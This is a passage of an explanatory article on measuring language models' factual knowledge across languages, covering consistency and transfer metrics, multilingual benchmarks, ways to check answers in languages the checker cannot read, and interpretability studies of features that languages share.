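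Scoring requires a list of accepted answers in each language, including alternative spellings. The tester must also decide how to treat a correct answer in the wrong language. Von Rad and colleagues describe a model that answered "London" when the Spanish question required "Londres". A program that accepts only the Spanish name marks this as an error even though the model recalled the fact, so it is better to count such cases separately.

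### Accuracy, consistency and transfer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and in Swahili, with these results:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The accuracy gap is 80 minus 50, or 30 points. It measures how much worse the model serves Swahili speakers on these questions, but not whether the model knows the same facts in both languages. A model that got 50 questions right in each language would have no gap, even if the two sets of 50 had no questions in common.

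Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers in different languages, whether or not they are right. Some researchers count only correct answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, divide the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in at least one. In this example, that is 45 out of 85, or 53%. The broader definition also counts identical wrong answers. If 6 of the 15 questions the model got wrong in both languages had the same wrong answer in each, its answers would agree on 51 of the 100 questions. Consistency figures from two papers may not be comparable if the papers use different definitions.

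Of the 80 facts the model gave correctly in English, it also gave 45, or 56%, in Swahili. Goldman and colleagues call this percentage the transfer score. The score depends on the direction of transfer. Of the 50 facts the model gave correctly in Swahili, it also gave 45, or 90%, in English.

The 56% doesn't show that more than half of the model's English knowledge carried over into Swahili. If success in one language had nothing to do with success in the other, we would still expect 80% of 50 questions, or 40, to be right in both. The actual overlap is only five questions larger. A model can also learn famous facts separately from English and Swahili text, which increases the overlap without any transfer. And because the 56% is based on only 80 questions, its margin of error is about 11 percentage points. To show that a model uses in Swahili what it learned from English text, a tester needs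 facts that are rare or absent in Swahili text.

### Comparing whole rankings with RankC

Checking only the final answer misses near agreement. A model might rank El Vendrell just ahead of Barcelona in English and just behind it in Swahili. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed a measure called RankC that compares the order in which a model ranks a whole list of candidate answers. For languages $l$ and $l'$ and a set of $Q$ parallel questions, it is

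$$\text{RankC}(l,l')=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} w_j\,P@j, \qquad w_j=\frac{e^{-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}e^{-k}}$$

$N_i$ is the number of candidates for question $i$. $P@j$ is the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two languages have in common, ignoring order. The weights $w_j$ add up to one and fall steeply as $j$ grows, so agreement near the top matters most.

In the paper's own example, the question is about the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The top candidate is the same, so $P@1$ is 1. The top two have one candidate in common, so $P@2$ is 0.5, and the top three are the same set, so $P@3$ is 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the result is

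$$0.67\times 1+0.24\times 0.5+0.09\times 1=0.88$$

The film is in English, so both answers are wrong, yet the score is high. RankC measures consistency separately from accuracy, so developers should report both.

The 2023 paper treats two languages as highly consistent if they score about 63% or more, which is the weight of first place when there are ten candidates. But two languages that always rank the same candidate first would score at least about 79%, because the longer lists also share that candidate. A pair that scores 63% must therefore differ in its first choice on some questions. Scores also depend on the number of candidates. Two random rankings would average about 16% with ten candidates and 38% with four.

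In the 2026 evaluation by Qi, Wang and colleagues, before any attempt to improve its consistency, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39% on a test with about ten named candidates per question and 66% on an exam with four lettered options. Much of that difference may come from the format. A model that tends to choose A when it can't recall the answer will also look consistent across languages on lettered options.

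RankC requires a list of candidate answers and the model's probability for each, but many commercial services don't provide these probabilities. For open-ended answers, a tester has to count equivalent answers instead.

### Translated exams

The most common multilingual knowledge test is a translated exam. MMMLU is the English MMLU exam translated into 14 other languages, and Global-MMLU covers 42 languages. Because the questions are the same in every language, a lower score in Yoruba than in English can't come from harder questions, unless the translation made them harder.

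But a translated exam still covers the subject matter of the original. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2025) found that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that about 85% of those requiring geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. A Bengali score on such an exam therefore mostly measures how well the model handles American and general academic subjects in Bengali. It also provides little evidence of transfer, because the model could have learned the same chemistry and world history from texts in many languages. Since each question has four options, random guessing gets 25% on average.

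Developers often publish these scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists results on translated MMLU by language. With reasoning switched on, the model scored around 90% in most of the 14 languages, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. The faster version without extended reasoning scored about 82% in Swahili and 66% in Yoruba. On exam questions, the gap between major languages had nearly closed, but Yoruba was still well behind. An average across all 14 languages makes this hard to see, because a 10-point shortfall in one language lowers it by only 0.7 points. Readers also can't calculate transfer from such a table, because they would need the results for each question.

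### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* tests transfer between languages directly. Goldman and colleagues selected articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia and had at least 100 views in 2023. One was the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. Google's Gemini model wrote a question from the opening sentences of each article, and people checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. This left 384 facts, each in 12 languages. A model that names Meister when asked in Korean probably did not learn the fact from Korean text.

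Gemini 2.0 Pro, from early 2025, recalled 65% of the facts it knew in the original language when tested in other languages. The benchmark's main score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in both the original language and the language under test, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored about 42%. Together, these figures imply that it knew about 64% of the facts in the original language. In a series of Qwen 2.5 models, the main score kept rising with size, but the share of known facts recalled in other languages leveled off at around 14 billion parameters. Above that size, the main score rose mostly because the models knew more facts in the original language.

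The averages combine widely varying transfer rates. Transfer from Portuguese to Japanese was 23.5%, and from German to Indonesian it was 100%, although there were only 16 German questions. Transfer from Hindi to other languages (79%) was higher than from other languages to Hindi (60%).

The test uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. A fact with no Korean Wikipedia article may still appear on a Korean film site, in which case a correct answer in Korean is weaker evidence that the model learned the fact in another language. Wikipedia also becomes a less reliable stand-in over time, as people write new articles and developers add translated text to the training data.

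### Questions written locally

Another way to avoid an American exam is to start from what people in each place read about. *MultiLoKo*, by Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), draws on passages from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages. Annotators rated each topic from local (a singer unknown outside Sweden) to global (YouTube). Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language on the more local topics, and other people answered them to catch mistakes. *INCLUDE*, by Angelika Romanou and colleagues (2024), instead collects nearly 200,000 multiple-choice questions from existing local exams in 44 languages.

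These tests show whether a model knows what local users are likely to ask about. They can't rank languages fairly, because the Bengali questions may be harder than the Swedish ones. *MultiLoKo* partly solves this with human translations of every non-English question into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the best average, got 34% right in the local languages, about 6 points more than on the same questions in English. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference was 24 points, but some of that may reflect formatting rather than knowledge. The scoring required an exact match, and chat models often broke the required format, especially in English.

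Hupkes and Bogoychev also replaced the local questions with translations of the English ones. This changed a model's score in a single language by up to 22 points, but barely changed the ranking of the models. A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models but still mislead a developer about which language needs work. Machine translation lowered every model's score by between 2% and 34% relative to its score with human translations.

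### Questions whose answers should differ

GeoMLAMA and BLEnD test knowledge that depends on culture. GeoMLAMA, by Da Yin and colleagues (2022), covers everyday facts about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya in five languages. It found that the best language for asking about a country was often not that country's own. BLEnD, by Junho Myung and colleagues (2024), has questions on topics such as food and holidays in 16 countries and regions, with answers from people who live there. Models at the time answered questions about a place best in the local language if that language was widely used, but did better in English if the local language had little digital text.

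A question's wording determines what counts as correct. "Do people tip in restaurants in Japan?" should get the same answer in English and Japanese. Without "in Japan", the model has to infer the place from the language. Qi, Wang and colleagues removed country names from both benchmarks to see whether models adapted to the language of the question. Language identifies the place tolerably well for Japanese, but a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Mexico City. The answer key should therefore be written for a place rather than a language, and the tester should ask each question with and without the place name.

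### Translation errors in PolyFact

Testers can use a knowledge graph to generate thousands of questions that match exactly across languages. *PolyFact* has 58,807 facts in 12 languages, each with four answer options. Most are for training models to be more consistent, and 2,039 are for testing. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 54% accuracy in nine high-resource languages and 42% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It got only 5.3% of the facts right in all 12 languages. That is still far more than the 0.03% we would expect if its successes in different languages were unrelated, though easy facts must account for some of the overlap.

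For anyone building a test, the most instructive part of *PolyFact* is its list of things that went wrong. Von Rad and colleagues started with about 100,000 facts and discarded 41% of them. In the original version, a program that ignored the question and chose whichever option was most often correct on other questions scored 70%. This method worked equally well in every language, so it would have made models look both knowledgeable and consistent. After the researchers replaced the wrong options, the same program scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

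About 4% of the translated test questions had errors. Names were a common problem, because the translating model sometimes took a proper name for an ordinary word and translated its meaning. Among the answer labels most at risk of this error, 3.6% were wrong overall and 6.9% were wrong in Swahili. In Arabic, 784 questions about a person's country of citizenship had "municipality" in place of "country". The English questions also had errors, such as a wrong year for a film, which a faithful translation would reproduce. The researchers later checked the test facts against general knowledge and dropped another 484, of which 309 had defects that comparison with the English version could not have revealed.

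Even this cleaning relied mainly on a language model, with people checking samples. At an error rate of 4%, two of the 50 Swahili failures in the earlier example would be due to errors in the test, and a less careful translation could easily cause more. A fluent reader should check the failures before anyone calls them gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Names in different scripts

Even a correct translation can make a name hard to recognize. Casals's first name is Pablo in Spanish and Pau in Catalan, and Russian writers have spelled his surname both Казальс and Касальс. Neither Russian spelling shares any tokens with the Latin one.

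Bandarkar and colleagues used *ECLeKTic* and *MultiLoKo* to estimate how much this matters in five openly available reasoning models. They fitted a statistical model to predict whether each answer would be right, accounting for which reasoning model answered, the fact's original language and how well the reasoning model read the question's language. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the fact's original language. Once they had accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

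To test whether unfamiliar spellings explain some of the failures, they then placed the original-language form of the key name at the start of the model's reasoning. Across three models, this raised *ECLeKTic* accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. So unfamiliar spellings cause some failures, but supplying the name closed only a small part of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from the tests, since a rare name may have no settled spelling in another script.

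Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They also asked the models to translate the names in each fact, such as "France" and "Paris" in "the capital of France is Paris". When a model translated neither name correctly in either direction between two languages, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

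But a model that recognizes the names can still fail to recall the fact. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model aligned nearly all of the facts but recalled only 64% of them correctly in both languages. In the better multilingual models, failures to match a name are too rare to explain most of the inconsistency. The relationship between matching names and recalling facts is also partly built into the test, because a model that can't write "Paris" in Korean will fail both the translation and the question. Name translation is still an easy check. If a model fails on a fact, the tester can ask it to translate the names and then repeat the question with the English name in parentheses, which often improves recall.

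If that doesn't help, the tester can supply the original article. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the article in its original language, its transfer score rose from 62% to 96%, so it had little trouble understanding the question or reading across languages. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation with facts too recent for the models to have learned. Each model received two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, for example one in Korean that contained the fact and one in English that didn't. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.5, answered about equally well in either language, while three smaller open models did 12 to 18 points worse in English. A commercial model that answers correctly with the article and incorrectly without it most likely has trouble recalling the fact. This check doesn't work if the articles contradict each other,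 because the models tended to follow the one in the question's language.

### Eight models in Kazakh and Mongolian

There are still few results for smaller languages, and the available figures can exaggerate the problem. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Thirty questions covered general facts, reasoning and technical subjects, and 20 covered Kazakh and Mongolian culture. The average score was 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian.

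Aya Expanse accounts for about half of that gap. Its developers built it for multilingual use, but it scored 82% in English, 16% in Kazakh and 5% in Mongolian, and it often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz. Without it, the gap shrinks from 13.8 to about 6 points in Kazakh and from 16.7 to about 8 in Mongolian. The five models trained mainly on English, among them Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost an average of only 4 points in Kazakh and 5 in Mongolian. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost an average of 12 in Kazakh and 16 in Mongolian.

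These scores combine accuracy with fluency and completeness, so they don't measure knowledge alone. Average accuracy across all eight models was 78.5% in English, 65.5% in Kazakh and 62.7% in Mongolian. An automated judge did most of the grading, and with 50 questions a difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that the best models of late 2025 could answer many questions in languages with modest amounts of digital text. They also show why a developer should test each language separately, since a Kazakh speaker could not have predicted Aya Expanse's poor results in Kazakh from its English score.

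## Checking answers in a language the checker cannot read

Suppose a clinic wants to give patients a language model's answers in Swahili, but the nurse who has to approve them reads only English. She knows the medicine, but she can't tell whether an answer recommends one tablet or ten. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), which covers medical answers in Hausa, argues that the main danger in such a setting is fluent, confident and wrong advice, not a refusal to answer. The nurse could check the answers in several ways, from using a free translation to paying a Swahili-speaking clinician, but the cheaper ways miss important errors.

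### Translating the answer back

The easiest check is back-translation, in which a translation program turns the Swahili answer into English for the nurse to read. It exposes many plain errors, such as the wrong drug or a tenfold dose. But a translation program also predicts likely text, so it may replace an odd word with the one that usually appears in that position, which hides the error from the nurse.

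Digital Trends, citing a report by Rest of World, says machine translation confused smallpox with syphilis in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The article doesn't name the study, the translation program or the year, so the examples are unconfirmed and can't show how common such errors are today. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) lists mistranslation and omission as frequent problems, citing an error analysis from 2023. A nurse would notice "insecticides" in a literal back-translation. But a back-translation program that has processed "intravenous antibiotics" thousands of times might well restore the right word, and she would then approve a Tigrinya text that still had the wrong one.

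*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured how often this happens. The test passages came from operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages, and each contained one planted error, such as 300 hours instead of 30 or "should" instead of "must". EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, then translated the passages into English. Errors in numbers, units, opposites, obligations and negations were still visible in 87% of the back-translations. After the model was trained further on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the figure fell to 67%. For weakened obligations, it fell from 94% to 30%, although the prompt told the model not to correct anything.

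Standard translation-quality scores rose at the same time. They compare the output with the English original, so a program scores higher for restoring the original wording even when the translation it was given has a different meaning. This experiment suggests that a translator trained on a manufacturer's or hospital's own documents is less safe for checking translations of them than one without that training. It involved one small model and one manufacturer, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. With a different set-up, *AskQE* (2025) found that between 87% and 90% of planted errors could still be identified after back-translation, though it used GPT-4 to identify them.

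Similarity scores are a poor substitute for reading the back-translation. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial-grade models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, by having them translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and back. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, Haitian Creole averaged 0.955 and Spanish 0.954. Using a different model for the back-translation changed the overall average by only 0.001. These results are encouraging about the general quality of the translations, but one wrong dose or missing "not" barely changes the score of a whole document, and all the study's checks were automatic.

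People who do read the back-translation still miss errors. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share. Half of the translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants who saw a back-translation were right 72% of the time, and those who saw a language model's written assessment were right 69% of the time. Those who saw a table of questions about the English text, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation, did best at 77%, though their lead over plain back-translation could be chance. In most groups, participants were better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones. The question method is easy to copy. The nurse can ask how many tablets the patient should take, how often, and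 when to see a doctor, and compare the answers with what she would have advised.

She should also look at the Swahili text itself. She can read its numerals, and a simple program can compare its numbers and units with those in the back-translation. Oksanen's version caught the planted changes but also flagged harmless ones, such as "Nm" written as "N·m". Another program can identify the language. When Aya Expanse answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a back-translation into ordinary English would have hidden the problem.

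### Asking the same question in several languages

The nurse can also ask the model her question in English and compare the answers. In the earlier example, the model got 80 of 100 questions right in English and 50 right in Swahili. It gave equivalent answers in both languages to 51 questions, and 45 of those answers were right. A Swahili answer that matched the English one was right 88% of the time, while one that didn't match was right only 10% of the time (5 out of 49), so a mismatch is a good reason to reject the Swahili answer.

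The value of a match depends on how often the model makes the same mistake in both languages. If $r$ is the share of questions it gets right in both, and $s$ the share to which it gives the same wrong answer in both, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})=\frac{r}{r+s}$$

In the example, $r$ is 45% and $s$ is 6%. The model got 15 questions wrong in both languages. If it had given the same wrong answer in both languages on all 15, matching answers would be right only 75% of the time. That is below the 80% for its English answers overall, so the comparison would give the nurse no extra reason to trust an answer.

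Agreement is good evidence when a mistake in one language would probably differ from a mistake in the other. This is more likely if there are many possible wrong answers and the model learned the fact from independently written texts, such as a Kenyan and a British newspaper report of the same event. Agreement is weak evidence if both texts come from one source, such as a translated encyclopedia article, or if they repeat the same popular myth. It is also weak when there is an obvious guess. For example, a model that has learned only that Pablo Casals was Catalan may answer "Barcelona" in every language.

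Asking a second model has the same weakness. In Anyaegbuna and colleagues' study, four models produced very similar translations. The researchers treat this similarity as independent support for the translations' accuracy, but acknowledge that it may come from shared training approaches. Models trained on much of the same web text can easily make the same mistake.

Majority voting across languages can suppress the right answer. A model may have learned from German text who dubs Brad Pitt, as in Goldman and colleagues' test, but guess in 11 other languages. If enough of those guesses match, they outvote the German answer. Some medical answers should also differ between countries, because national guidelines recommend different drugs. The nurse can estimate $s$ by asking the model roughly 100 questions with known answers, but when languages disagree about a treatment, she needs to look the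 treatment up.

### Checking claims against sources

For medical questions, the checker can often look up the answer in national guidelines, which specify the drugs to try first, the drugs to avoid and the symptoms that require immediate referral. She divides the back-translated answer into separate claims, looks for a passage on each, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. This can catch an error that the model repeats in every language. It can't catch an error in the guideline itself, and she can easily overlook an omission, because every claim in an answer may be supported even when an essential warning is missing.

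Programs can do part of this work. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 research competition, entrants had to mark the exact stretches of false text in models' answers in 14 languages. The system in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025) compared claims with Wikipedia, added a classifier trained on typical patterns of false text, and placed in the top ten in eight languages. The system in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) came first in Arabic and Basque by having one model mark suspect passages and three others vote on them.

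Even good entries often marked different text from the human annotators. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports a high ranking with an average overlap of 0.53. Overlap is the amount of text that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the amount that either marked. If each marks ten words, a score of 0.53 means they share about seven. Such a program can direct the nurse to suspicious passages, but she shouldn't assume unmarked text is correct.

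The language of the source also matters. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages, with the questions and answers always in English. On the harder questions, scores averaged 0.456 when the article was in English and were 0.078 (about 17%) lower when it was in one of 16 other languages, ranging from Basque to Fon. The gap was generally larger for languages with less digital text.

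Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The main score counts words in common with an English reference answer, and a model that reads an English article can copy its wording. With a Portuguese article, the model has to choose its own English words, which may be equally correct but match less well. Switching from English to Portuguese, a high-resource language, lowered the score by 0.061, while the 16 other languages averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese. There also seems to be a real difference in comprehension, because human raters preferred the answers from higher-resource languages in 62% of the comparisons where they had a preference. But the raters agreed poorly with one another about how good individual answers were.

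The commercial models in *Where's Waldo?* used Korean and English articles about equally well, so the loss may be small for well-supported languages. An official English edition of a guideline, if one exists, is still the better choice because the nurse can read the passage herself. She should check that it is as recent as the local edition.

### Using an automated judge

Someone in the nurse's position with thousands of answers to check will want an automated judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of false answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers it leaves unflagged. Both can differ between languages.

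In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested how consistently each of five models from 2024 or earlier judged the same answer across parallel material in 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because Fu and Liu showed the judges only correct answers. Most verdicts were therefore "correct", and the agreement expected by chance was very high. On reading-comprehension questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers with a kappa of only 0.14. Those two figures imply that its verdicts on the same answer in two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's results on mathematics are more troubling, because it rejected 15% of the correct answers. The experiment measures how often judges accept correct answers but not how often they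 catch wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100% for accuracy.

The evidence on sensitivity is less reassuring. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of published papers, cites a 2024 study that tested GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give high scores where human opinions differed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A lenient judge misses false answers, and developers often have no colleague who can check answers in these languages.

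The same survey examined 33 papers that used automated judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Eight did not check the judge, and three of those eight used judges on answers in low-resource languages. One paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

Training can improve a judge. Oksanen also had EuroLLM-1.7B read the English original and the translation together and report any difference. It found 22% of errors of the same five kinds before training, and 90% after training on about 9,000 planted errors and 8,000 correct pairs. It still caught only 62% of changed units, and most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false. It also needs an English original, which the nurse doesn't have if the model wrote its answer directly in Swahili.

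### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's flags include some correct answers and leave out some false ones. If $t$ is the true share of false answers, the share it flags is

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times t+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-t)$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

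A report that gives only the share of answers a judge flags can make a model look equally accurate in two languages when it isn't. Suppose the judge flags 20% of the model's answers in both Korean and Swahili, with a specificity of 0.90 in each, so it wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If its sensitivity is 0.70 in Korean, the true error rate is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 16.7%. If its sensitivity is 0.50 in Swahili, the true error rate is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10), or 25%. Among 1,000 Swahili answers, 250 would be false, and the judge would flag 125 of them plus 75 of the 750 correct answers, for a total of 200.

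To use the formula, the tester needs answers in each language that qualified people have already marked as true or false. The false ones should be the model's own mistakes, because a judge may find planted errors easier to catch. The margin of error for $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{1.96}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}+\frac{t^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-t)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}}$$

Here $Se$ and $Sp$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and $q$ is the share of the $N$ graded answers that the judge flagged. $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of false and correct answers in the human-checked sample. With 2,000 judged answers per language, and 100 false and 200 correct answers in each human-checked sample, the margin is about 7 percentage points in Korean and 11 in Swahili. These margins are too wide to show that the two languages differ. Showing a difference would take about 330 false and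 670 correct human-checked answers in each language.

A tester who can have this many answers checked by a qualified speaker may not need the judge. If the speaker checks 300 Korean answers picked at random, the error rate in that sample has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the speaker instead checks 100 answers the judge flagged and 200 it did not, and the tester weights the two groups by their shares of all answers, the margin is about 3.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is most useful when one set of human-checked answers can be reused for many later batches. The tester has to measure sensitivity and specificity again whenever the judge, the subject or the model under test changes, because they may change too. The correction is useless if the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because such a judge flags correct answers about as often as false ones.

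### False statements in 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used a similar correction in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, the broadest estimate of how often models make false statements in different languages. They put about 51,000 questions, based on Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, to 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a detector to compare each answer with the article and mark false tokens. To correct for the detector's errors, they multiplied the share of tokens it marked by its precision (the share of marked tokens that really are false) and divided the result by its sensitivity.

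Averaged across languages, between 7% and 12% of the tokens were false, depending on the model. The rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%) and highest in Hebrew (16.8%), and it showed no relation to how much digital text a language has. By contrast, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested English, German, Danish and Icelandic and found higher rates in the lower-resource languages. This was especially true of Icelandic, where up to 60% of answers from a very small model contained at least one false statement. The 60% isn't comparable with the 7% to 12% because it counts whole answers instead of tokens.

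I would not conclude from the larger study that Sindhi speakers get more truthful answers than Hebrew speakers. For 25 of the 30 languages, including Sindhi, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured the detector on errors that GPT-4 had inserted. If the detector misses a larger share of real errors than of inserted ones in Sindhi, the true rate there is higher than 5.8%. They compared inserted errors with human labels in five languages and got similar estimates, but all five were high-resource.

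Precision also depends on how common errors are in the test material. The Korean judge above has a precision of 87.5% on a test set where half the answers are false, but only 58% on the real answers, of which 16.7% are false. Correcting the observed 20% with the test-set precision gives 20% × 0.875 / 0.70 = 25%, instead of the true 16.7%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured precision on answers that GPT-4 had filled with errors, so their rates may be too high for the same reason. The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen formula is that it uses sensitivity and specificity, which don't change merely because errors become rarer.

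### Paying qualified native speakers

A Swahili-speaking clinician can catch nearly everything the other methods miss, including ambiguous instructions, an insulting tone or a word with a different meaning in the patient's region. A fluent speaker without medical training may not know that a dose is dangerous. According to Oksanen, an international standard recommends that technical manuals be translated by people who know the product, speak both languages fluently and grew up with the one they translate into. Such people are hard to find for every language. If the clinic can't find one, a translator and the nurse can go through the answer together.

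Human reviewers also disagree with one another. The five bilingual annotators in *Should I Share this Translation?* agreed only moderately on which translations were safe (kappa 0.45). In Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' study, annotators agreed more with GPT-4's labels than with each other. Two people should therefore review at least some of the same answers, with a third to settle disagreements.

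Cheaper checks can help decide which answers the speakers read. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, ranking them by how much of the original wording was lost when a program translated them back into Pali. The worst-ranked 20% contained 67% of the major errors, compared with the 20% expected from a random selection. However, the sample included an unusually large number of risky translations, which made the ranking easier. The other third of the major errors were in translations that nobody would have reviewed, so the clinic should pay its reviewers to read a random sample of the unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones.

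## Looking inside a model for what its languages share

A model that gets Casals's birthplace right in English and wrong in Swahili may have failed to connect the Swahili question with the fact it learned from English text, or it may have made the connection and then failed to produce the right name in Swahili. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. An investigator who has the model's parameters can record its internal activity between the question and the answer, and change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

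A model processes text in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds another vector to it. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers can read predictions from a model's middle layers, or compare its activation patterns when it processes the same sentence in two languages. Both methods show what information a layer contains. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers copy an activation pattern from one run into another and check whether the answer changes to match.

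### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the final step to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and "norm" rescales it. The matrix $W$ gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. One of their prompts asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur" (flower). The early layers gave no sensible prediction. In the middle layers, the most probable word was "flower", although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word 花 overtook it only near the end of the network.

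Some researchers have proposed that a multilingual model works in three stages. In their account, early layers turn the words of the input language into concepts, middle layers work with those concepts, and late layers express the result in the output language. They also argued that the concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. Some later papers went further and described the process as internal translation into English and back.

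### "The opposite of small" in English, French and Chinese

A vector contains many kinds of information, and the logit lens shows only its nearest words. Other methods try to split the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to an identifiable property of the text, such as its language or a concept. To find features, researchers can train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's layers compute with only a few features active at a time. A person or another model then looks at the texts where a feature is most active and decides what it stands for.

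Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness became active whether the word was "small", "petit" or 小, and so did features for finding an opposite. These two groups of features together activated others for largeness. Separate features represented the language of the sentence and, combined with largeness, raised the probability of the right word, such as "grand" in French or 大 in Chinese.

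The researchers then changed the features while the model was running. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each sentence. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. These swaps are the study's strongest evidence, because changing features that merely accompanied the answer would not have changed it so predictably.

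English still seemed to be the default output, because the largeness features had strong direct links to the English answer, while the French and Chinese answers depended more on additional language features. The proportion of features shared between languages may increase with model size, since it was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

Lindsey and colleagues followed one simple task in detail and sorted the features by hand into groups such as "antonym". They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the antonym example is tidier than most.

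### Repeating the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of the experiment in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. It examines neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Many researchers had considered neurons too hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The 54 prompts ask for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages.

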